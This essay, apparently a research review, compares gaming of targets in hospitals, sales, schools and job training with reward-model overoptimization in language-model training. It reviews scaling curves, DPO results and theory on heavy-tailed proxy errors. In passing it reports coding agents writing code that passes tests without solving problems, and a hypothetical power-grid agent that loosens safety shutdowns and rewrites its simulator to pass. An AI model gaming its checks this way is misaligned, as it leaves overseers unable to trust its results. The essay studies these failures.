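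The estimate for deaths requires more assumptions than the estimate for waits. Patients whom doctors hurried through before the deadline would have waited longer without the target, and patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so the researchers had to adjust for the mix of hurried and other patients. They assumed that doctors didn't choose whom to hurry based on how ill the patients were. But the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The researchers also assumed that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors neglected those patients to save time for others, the estimate would miss the harm, but several checks found no sign of such neglect.

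The study compares waits with and without the deadline while holding staff and computer systems constant, so it also leaves out the wider changes that hospitals made to meet the target. At nine hospitals described by NEJM Clinician, the share of patients who left within four hours ranged from 76% to 95% before the target and from 86% to 99% afterward. A similar rule in Australia reduced crowding, but Open Forum reports that a study of 16 hospitals there could not determine whether the rule reduced deaths within 30 days.

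### One point on the curve

In the notation used for pay, b is very large at a threshold and close to zero far from it. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2016) found evidence of this at a Swedish retail chain. Under monthly quotas, weaker salespeople tended to give up late in the month. Their sales improved under daily quotas, which gave them a new chance each day.

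Bunching therefore shows how people respond at one point, not how gaming would grow if the reward were twice as large. Even at that point, a large spike at an income threshold could mean that people change their incomes a lot to reach it, or that many would have earned about that much anyway. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that the amount of bunching doesn't reveal the size of the response without some assumption about how people differ.

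Several thresholds with different stakes would be more informative than one. The Regents exams had minor cutoffs at 75 and 85, which some colleges and high schools used, and the spikes there were much smaller than at 65. This suggests that gaming rises with the stakes, but nobody has measured the stakes of a diploma and a college's entry rule on a common scale, so the shape of the relationship is unknown. England cut its fine per late patient from about $300 to $170 in 2015, which might have allowed a comparison between two levels of pressure, but Gruber and colleagues' data end in 2013.

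### Pass/fail rewards in model training

A reward model gives a smooth score, so a slightly more flattering answer can get a slightly higher rating at any level of quality. When a program checks a model's code, developers often give a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. This is a notch, like a pass mark, but a teacher can see that a pupil is one point short, whereas in training, code that fails one test gets the same zero as nonsense.

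In one common training method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers fail or all pass, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers independently. If each has a 1% chance of passing, all eight fail 92% of the time, and at 99% all eight pass equally often. At 50%, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. Training therefore has the most effect on problems the model sometimes solves, much as a quota has the most effect on salespeople who might reach it.

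*Bonuses versus commissions* compares the two kinds of reward at one firm. Salespeople brought in less short-term revenue and manipulated the timing of sales more under a bonus for reaching a quota than under a smooth commission, but they neglected unpaid tasks less. The study's explanation is that people who have met their quota can spend time on other work.

Pass/fail training has a similar advantage, because the pressure fades once nearly every answer passes. With a reward model, the pressure continues because the model can keep scoring one good answer above another. But a pass/fail reward gives full credit to code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and some coding agents have learned to write such code.

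Researchers who study language models can sample answers from the reference policy to see what the distribution would have looked like without the reward, instead of guessing. A developer who rewarded code for passing at least eight of ten tests could count how many more answers passed exactly eight after training than before, but would still need tests that the training did not reward to find out whether the code had improved. A smooth reward may not produce a spike. If a model becomes slightly more flattering in every answer, the effect is like adding three marks to every exam paper, and detecting it takes a separate judge of quality.

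## Experiments that optimize language models against a reward model

A computer program can judge every answer at little expense, which is the main reason Gao and colleagues could measure a whole curve, whereas the Malawi experiment compared five rates of pay. With best-of-n, a researcher who has rated 1,000 answers to a prompt can calculate the average result for every n from 1 to 1,000, because those answers contain many smaller samples. Later researchers compare their results with the curves from Gao and colleagues' 2022 study.

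### A large judge and smaller imitations

Gao and colleagues' gold judge was a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The language model they optimized had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and answered a wide range of instructions. The gold judge rated this model's answers in pairs, and the higher-rated answer always counted as the preferred one.

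The researchers trained proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller ones because they did little better than guessing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same design and explains that the gold judge is generally much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

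One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The usual answer is a sponge. These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters rated highest as the number of draws grew:

| Draws | Answer kept | Proxy rating | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused remark about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
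| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy rating never falls, but the gold rating goes up and down. Smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

### Two equations for the gold rating

Gao and colleagues fitted a different equation for each way of optimizing answers:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

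R is the average gold rating minus the reference policy's average, and d is the distance from the reference policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two equations. Logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold rating peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (One chart caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The rating returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

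For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The rating peaks at this distance, and its height there is β times the distance. The rating returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the distance to the peak.

The paper plots the constants without listing them, so the next table uses invented values, chosen so that both curves peak at d = 2 with a height of 1. For best-of-n, α is 1 and β is 0.25. For reinforcement learning, α is 0.847 and β is 0.5.

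| d | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 0.21 |

At d = 4, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning keeps more than half. But the two methods increase d in very different ways, so the same d can mean different amounts of optimization pressure, and this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

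Even within one laboratory and one family of models, the form of the equation relating optimization to reward depended on the optimization method. Researchers who test whether organizations follow the same equation as language models therefore have to specify which equation they are testing.

Gao and colleagues also have no equation for the gap, because they found no satisfactory fit for the proxy's own rating. That rating rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted it poorly, and their equations predicted ratings that were too low at large distances.

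### How well the equations were tested

Gao and colleagues chose both equations by trying different ones on their data; no theory required either one. They chose the best-of-n equation before the run to n = 60,000, and it also fit the results of that run, so it does more than summarize the earlier data. The run extended the range of d from about 2.43 (where K = log 1,000 − 999/1,000 = 5.91) to about 3.16 (where K = 10.0).

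In the invented example, the gold rating peaks at about 147 draws. At 1,000 draws it is 0.95, only 5% below the peak, and a curve that simply leveled off might fit nearly as well. At 60,000 draws it is 0.66, too low to fit a plateau, so the extra draws did test whether the rating declines after the peak. The rating would not return to zero until about 24 million draws per prompt, so that part of the parabola is an extrapolation.

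The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. The researchers fitted the equation to the early part of each curve and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the equation.

The reinforcement-learning equation has an infinite slope at the start, because −β log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say the equation probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but the new equation predicted much worse at larger distances.

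The researchers also considered a power law, R = d(α − βd^γ). When γ is 1, this is the best-of-n parabola. As γ shrinks toward zero, with α and β adjusted to match, it approaches the logarithmic equation. The best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, so the researchers used the logarithmic equation, which has one fewer constant. The two equations are therefore the ends of a continuous range, and their difference in form may just be a difference in γ.

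### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With larger proxies, β fell smoothly, so the curve bent less. In best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for proxies of every size. The constants that varied followed roughly logarithmic trends, so a tenfold increase in proxy size had about the same effect on each constant at any starting size.

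This lets a developer predict the peak for a proxy of a new size, but the prediction for reinforcement learning is sensitive to small errors. Suppose α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Under the reinforcement-learning equation, the peak moves from d = 2.72 to 4.48 and becomes 32% higher. Under the best-of-n equation, the same change moves the peak 25% farther out and makes it 25% higher.

More training data also raised the gold rating and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing would give an average error of 0.693 on the researchers' measure. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons the error was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

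The size of the language model being optimized made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same K, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold ratings. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that they could have missed a trend.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. As proxy judges, they used language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and stated which was better. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. For the story-writing model with 4 billion parameters, the best verdict-only judge had 14 billion, so enlarging a judge can help even when it is already bigger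 than the model it trains.

When the judges reasoned first, larger writers peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter model did best around training step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter model around step 320. The two smaller models were still near their best when the recorded runs ended, at about step 460. This qualifies the earlier finding without contradicting it, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured K. A larger model could peak at the same K but reach it in fewer steps.

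Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies that are equally accurate on test data will hold up equally well under optimization. The new results fit this idea less well. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, yet training against the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also produced a better writer when the judge was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain why the verdict-only judges produced better writers.

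### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). They train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The language model then also serves as a reward model, because developers can rate an answer by how much its probability has increased since the start of training.

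In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same hump in this kind of training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far the model could move from the reference policy. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

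This win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved farther from their starting point. Models that were allowed to move far did best after seeing about a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline remained after correcting for summary length. The researchers saw similar curves with another model, Gemma 2, and another set of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning equation fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in K. A parabola in d, the kind of curve they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their equation. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d but don't show which of the two equations is better. Neither equation can be right at very large distances, because both eventually give win rates below zero.

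In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. With IPO, the largest showed little or no decline. Under DPO, enlarging the language model also enlarges its built-in reward model, and larger reward models reduced overoptimization in the 2022 study. This may explain why model size mattered more here than in 2022, when the size of the language model had only a weak effect.

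### Curves without a hump

Later work has found the same divergence between score and outcome with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model using scores on written checklists. On medical questions, the model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its checklist score rose to 72%.

However, true quality does not always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n.

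*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true outcome can change as best-of-n and similar methods optimize harder against a reward model. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper presents a theorem that the outcome can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward is.

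That claim is too strong, because the average outcome can change direction more than once. Suppose the true rating is 1 for answers between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the proxy rating, 1 for the top thousandth, and 0 for all others. The average outcome is then 0.20 with one draw, 0.30 with three, 0.03 with twenty and 0.99 with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true rating changes direction at most once as the proxy rating rises. That may well be common, but it is an assumption about how the proxy goes wrong.

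### How the peak grows with the amount of data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to supply the equation for data that the 2022 study lacked. They begin with a simplified model in which the gold ratings of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If a share p of answers is relevant to any given prompt, the data can help choose among about 2pM of them.

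The highest of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), so the amount of data puts a ceiling on the gain. The distance from the reference policy puts another ceiling on it, σ√(2K). Together:

average gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. They conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller K would waste data and a larger one would risk overoptimization. The formula describes only the maximum gain possible. Once K is large enough for the data to be the limit, that maximum stays constant as K grows, so the formula does not predict the decline in outcomes that overoptimization would cause.

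At distance d, the ceiling is 1.41σd, which is a straight line. This confirms the fault in the 2022 equation for reinforcement learning, because the equation's infinite slope at zero would put its curve above that line at small distances. With σ = 1, the invented curve in the earlier table exceeds the ceiling at distances below about 0.32.

To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n, then compared equations for how this peak grew with M.

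The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M and M fitted far worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. When the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than its square root, at 0.954 against 0.951. Without noise, the square root had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies.

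The two forms are hard to tell apart because each is fitted with a free starting level and a free slope. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root rises almost linearly with log M. If both curves pass through the same two endpoints, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even after another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, their predicted gains would differ by only about 13%. Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns to data, which is the finding a developer would act on.

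Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that gives more weight to highly rated answers in a fixed sample, which they used as an idealized version of reinforcement learning. The two methods gave nearly the same results. They did not train a language model against their proxies.

### When the gold judge is also a model

All these experiments use another model's rating as the true outcome. In the riddle about holes, the gold judge gave 0.55 to the pothole, the answer selected from 30,000 draws, and only 0.48 to the sponge, the correct answer.

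A fault shared by the proxy and the gold judge could be more serious than random mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, for example, optimization will raise both ratings, and the measured gap will be smaller than the gap a person would find. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models' ratings tend to be correlated. If the two judges share a fault, human approval could peak earlier than the gold rating does.

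Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. But agreement on stories written by people doesn't guarantee good judgment of stories from a heavily optimized model. In one of their settings, for example, 94% of the stories began with the same line at the verdict-only run's highest-rated stage, which readers of more than one story would surely notice.

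The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the proxies, so it may have favored writers trained by judges like itself. To check, the researchers had a much larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from writers trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the writer trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm or overturn the gold judge's ranking.

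## When errors in a proxy make the true outcome fall

The effect of optimizing hard against a reward model depends on how large its errors get and which answers they affect. A model that misjudges many answers can still be safe to optimize, while one that is right about nearly all of them can still make the true outcome worse. Researchers have worked out several cases exactly, and only in some of them does the true outcome rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed.

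### Luck in the score

The simplest error is random noise. Suppose the score is U = X + Z, where X is the true outcome and Z is luck. Both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. Among cases with score u, the average true outcome is

E[X | U = u] = u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, so the outcome rises on average by two thirds of any gain in the score. The fraction is the same at every score, so noise of this kind can't produce an inverted U. Picking the best of 10 cases raises the average score by 1.9 and the average outcome by 1.3. Picking the best of 10,000 raises them by 4.7 and 3.1, which widens the gap from 0.6 to 1.6.

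A firm that gives a bonus to its top salespeople makes this kind of error, because some of the winners only had a lucky quarter. Judging people on ten quarters would cut the variance of the luck to 0.05, and 95% of the winners' lead would then be real. Luck creates a gap here only because the firm picks winners, which is all that best-of-n does. Across the whole workforce, good and bad luck cancel out, so doubling everyone's commission leaves the average luck at zero.

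Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to errors that are correlated with the outcome. If they are still jointly normal, with covariance c, the fraction becomes (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). A covariance of 0.3 lowers the two thirds to 62%, and −0.3 raises it to 78%. They assume that the outcome varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if the outcome has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the outcome falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. The relationship between outcome and score is still a straight line, so the outcome either falls from the start or never falls.

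### Errors with heavy tails

Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns. In this invented example, half of all answers are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. Each answer's score is its worth plus an independent random error, and we keep only the answers that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept answers that are good.

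| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds any z above 1 with probability 1/z³.

To pass the threshold, a bad answer needs one more point of luck than a good one. With normal errors, the chance of getting that extra point falls as the threshold rises, so a high threshold removes the bad answers. With exponential errors, the chance is the same at every threshold, so stricter selection stops helping. With power-law errors, an answer lucky enough to gain 99 points could almost as easily have gained 100, so a high threshold barely separates good answers from bad ones.

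*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the plateau and the hump also occur when outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that strict selection eventually loses all its benefit for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided the outcome has a much thinner tail. In these cases the outcome falls back to its starting level. Independent errors can't push it any lower, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

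Even a high correlation between score and outcome gives limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is only a rough guide. If true outcomes also have a heavy tail, the threshold can be much smaller, and in one of their examples it is about one in four million.

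Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach any average rating with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like, by occasionally giving an extremely overrated answer. With the power-law errors in the table, a model could give answers rated above 1,000 in 1% of cases, while the other 99% of its answers were no better than before. This would raise its average rating by more than 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, compared with about 5,000 nats if the errors were normal.

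Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by using them to rate thousands of random and model-written texts. Apart from one ambiguous result on random text, the ratings looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the reward models would overrate. A language model that produced the highest-rated of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by 13 nats and raised its average rating by about 0.02. A better search might find a text that is overrated by more, and light-tailed ratings suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

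If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, this theory doesn't explain why the outcome would fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, so the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Errors that depend on the answer

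*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates dependent errors with five possible answers and two faulty scores, all with invented numbers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

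If best-of-n uses the first score, the average outcome rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, then falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000. The first score overrates d and e, which are too rare to turn up often in a small sample. The second score overrates the most common answer, so the average outcome drops to 0.18 with two draws and almost to zero with eight. With enough draws, selecting by either score gives a worse average outcome than a single draw, which can't happen when the errors are independent.

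Khalaf and colleagues give a rule for where such curves turn in a softer version of best-of-n, which favors highly rated answers but sometimes picks a lower-rated one. More pressure helps as long as higher-rated answers are better on average among those the method tends to pick. The outcome peaks when the correlation between rating and true quality among those answers reaches zero. In one experiment, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a score that was accurate except at the very top, where they reversed it. As pressure increased, the outcome rose and then fell.

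The same rule explains the other shapes on the list. When the noise is independent and normal, higher-ranked answers are better at every level, so the outcome improves steadily. The second score in the table misranks the most common answers, so the outcome declines immediately.

The true outcome falls and then rises when the score ranks bad answers above mediocre ones but still ranks the best answers highest. Suppose 70% of answers admit ignorance and are worth 0.5, 28% are confident and wrong and worth 0, and 2% are confident and right and worth 1. If the score ranks them in that order, from lowest to highest, the average outcome of picking the highest-scoring answer falls from 0.37 with one draw to 0.17 with six, then rises to 0.87 with 100. A developer who stopped after six draws would wrongly conclude that the score was useless.

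In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for log-normal errors, which are also heavy-tailed, the true outcome seemed to rise, fall and rise again, but they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Either way, Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that the outcome would eventually return to its starting level.

When a proxy's errors depend on the true outcome, stricter selection can also make the average outcome fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the outcome, but extreme errors are most common in the worst cases.

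In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true outcome averages 1 and can't go below 0, and very large errors occur almost only when the outcome is close to 0. With one choice of tail for the errors, cases scoring above 100 on the proxy have an average outcome of about 0.0001. With a thinner tail, the average is about 0.000001, so thin tails aren't always safer. These examples show what is possible, but nobody claims that a particular reward model behaves this way.

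### Running out of room

The outcome can also fall when the score contains no randomness. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and the score and the true reward each rise fastest in one direction. Training pushes the policy in the score's direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too, until the policy reaches a side of the solid. From there the policy can only move along the side, which may lower the true reward.

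Baker's model of pay behaves the same way if we limit working hours. Suppose an hour spent on basic skills adds 2 points to a teacher's score and 1 to the true outcome, while an hour on reasoning adds 1 to the score and 2 to the outcome. The teacher spends 2b hours on basic skills and b hours on reasoning, up to a total of three hours. The outcome is therefore 4b until the hours run out at b = 1. Raising b further moves time from reasoning to basic skills. By b = 3 the teacher spends all three hours on basic skills, and the score has risen from 5 to 6 while the outcome has fallen from 4 to 3.

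This inverted U doesn't depend on luck, scruples or cheating. It also suggests that the same bonus could help where teachers have spare time, as in the Indian trial, but do harm where they don't.

Karwowski and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and the scores, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in language models or workplaces.

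### When there are too many outcomes to rate

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a score must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In their model, nearly all outcomes are bad, and the designer doesn't know which ones the agent will be able to bring about. The score must therefore identify enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable. They prove that this takes at least D/p bits of information. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows with the difference between a safe result and the result of maximizing a meaningless score.

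Suppose p is one in a million, a safe result is worth 0.5 and a meaningless score leads to results worth about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits, and the score needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons behind Gao and colleagues' proxies would supply at most 90,000 bits, which is far too few.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which makes the designer's task unrealistically hard. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p could still be tiny. That seems doubtful for broad groups. If every outcome in which the power stays on were equally good, a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, and the designer would need to put very little information into the score.

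They also prove that limited optimization can do better than none, even with a score that contains very little information, as long as the designer chooses the right score and amount of pressure. Weak or random behavior is fairly harmless in their model because an agent needs skill to bring about an extreme outcome. These results imply that performance can improve with capability and then collapse, but they don't give an equation for the curve in between.

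### Errors that respond to the incentive

How much luck affects a salesperson's quarterly sales doesn't depend on the size of the bonus. But when a hospital manager alters a waiting list to meet a target, the error exists only because of the target.

A hypothetical clinic has perfectly accurate records, and 100 of its patients wait too long each month. Altering a record takes trouble and carries risk for a clerk, which we can value at $0 to $100, spread evenly across those 100 patients' records. With no reward, clerks alter nothing. If the clinic pays them $20 for each patient recorded as seen on time, they alter 20 records, and at $60 they alter 60.

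The error grows with b even though the score was originally perfect, and studying the old records could not have revealed it. Averaging over more months wouldn't help, because the clerks would alter those records too. Whether patients wait longer depends on how much harm altering the records does, for instance by taking up time or hiding a shortage of doctors. Dafny's hospital study fits the pattern of error growing with the incentive, since recorded severity rose most where the price difference grew most.

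Best-of-n doesn't create new errors in this way, because the model writes the same kinds of answers at every n. Reinforcement learning is more like the clinic, because it can make a model produce answers that it almost never gave before.

Revising a model's instructions can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revision that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of answers whose reasoning satisfied the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

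Sometimes the people or equipment around the system change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm that gradually shifts users' tastes toward whatever it shows them, and a test that underestimates this shift. Test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest test score had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction was 56,539.

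Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the settings that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator, which could have been accurate until then, so that the agent's code still passes.

One could still describe all of these errors as fixed, because the clinic's system always accepted false entries and the agent could always have changed the simulator. On that view, clerks and training processes both exploit existing flaws and differ mainly in how they find them, which can affect the shape of the curve. Best-of-n reaches a rare flaw gradually, and answer e in the table needs about 138 draws to have an even chance of appearing. A clerk who understands the target can start altering records as soon as the reward makes it worthwhile.

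## How gaming develops over years in institutions and over training steps in models

People in a large organization can take years to discover how to game a target. A language model also changes gradually, because each training step makes highly rated answers only a little more likely. In both cases, a rise in gaming over time does not necessarily mean that the pressure is rising.

### Job training centers and the day of measurement

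From 1982 the US government funded job training for poor people through more than 620 local centers, and gave larger budgets to centers that met their targets. The program aimed to raise trainees' earnings lastingly, but the most important score was the share of trainees who had a job on the day their center closed their case. Centers had some choice over when to close a case.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, follow this program and its rules over two decades. Under its predecessor, which tried out similar scores without tying money to them, some centers kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact. The Department of Labor then required centers to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without services. On average, centers closed the case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise, they closed it as soon as the trainee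 found a job, or on the last day allowed if the trainee found none. Their employment rates would have been about 20% lower if they had had to report on the day training ended.

Centers that timed closing dates the most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think that watching for the best date took staff away from training, though centers that trained people badly may also have had more need to time the dates.

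In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment over the three months after a case closed. When Courty and Marschke surveyed managers in 1994, nine of the eleven who answered the question said their centers now tried to keep people in work during that period. Some centers paid for childcare or clothing, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month, then stopped calling. A reform in 2000 extended the period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training.

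Each new rule made one trick less useful, and the centers found others, so gaming here did not follow a single curve. The 90-day rule also limited how far anyone could delay the closing date, so that kind of gaming must have leveled off, but only because the department restricted it.

### Testing whether rewarding a measure spoils it

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the program's short-run scores were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to its long-run effects. Gaming could explain this, but the scores might have been poor measures of those effects from the start. To distinguish these explanations, Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, compare how closely a measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after the organization starts rewarding that measure. If the association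 weakens, the reward has probably distorted the measure.

Suppose each center's score is its true value plus luck, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 1/√2, or 0.71. Centers start to game their scores once they are paid for them, some far more than others. If the gaming has a variance of 2 and is independent of both true value and luck, the correlation drops to 1/√4, or 0.5.

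The test cannot detect gaming that inflates every center's score by the same amount, because the correlation would stay at 0.71 however large the amount. It can also indicate gaming where there is none, because a reward that brings the worst centers up to the level of the rest leaves less true variation between centers, which can lower the correlation.

For the job training program, Courty and Marschke report evidence "consistent with the existence of distortions", which is fairly weak support. Sloof and van Praag applied the test to Economic Value Added, a profit measure that some firms use to set managers' pay. They compared firms that adopted it with other firms and concluded that it was distorted too. Neither result shows how the distortion grows, because a before-and-after comparison covers only two points in time.

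The test also needs data from a period when nobody was rewarded for the measure, and an estimate of true value for the same period. Such estimates are expensive for job training. An experiment at just 16 of the centers took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

### School scores before and after a new test

Schools have better records, because districts replace their tests from time to time. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third graders in a large, poor American city district that published each school's results. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

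Scores are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. These are the math results for the median school:

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | |
| 1987 | | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

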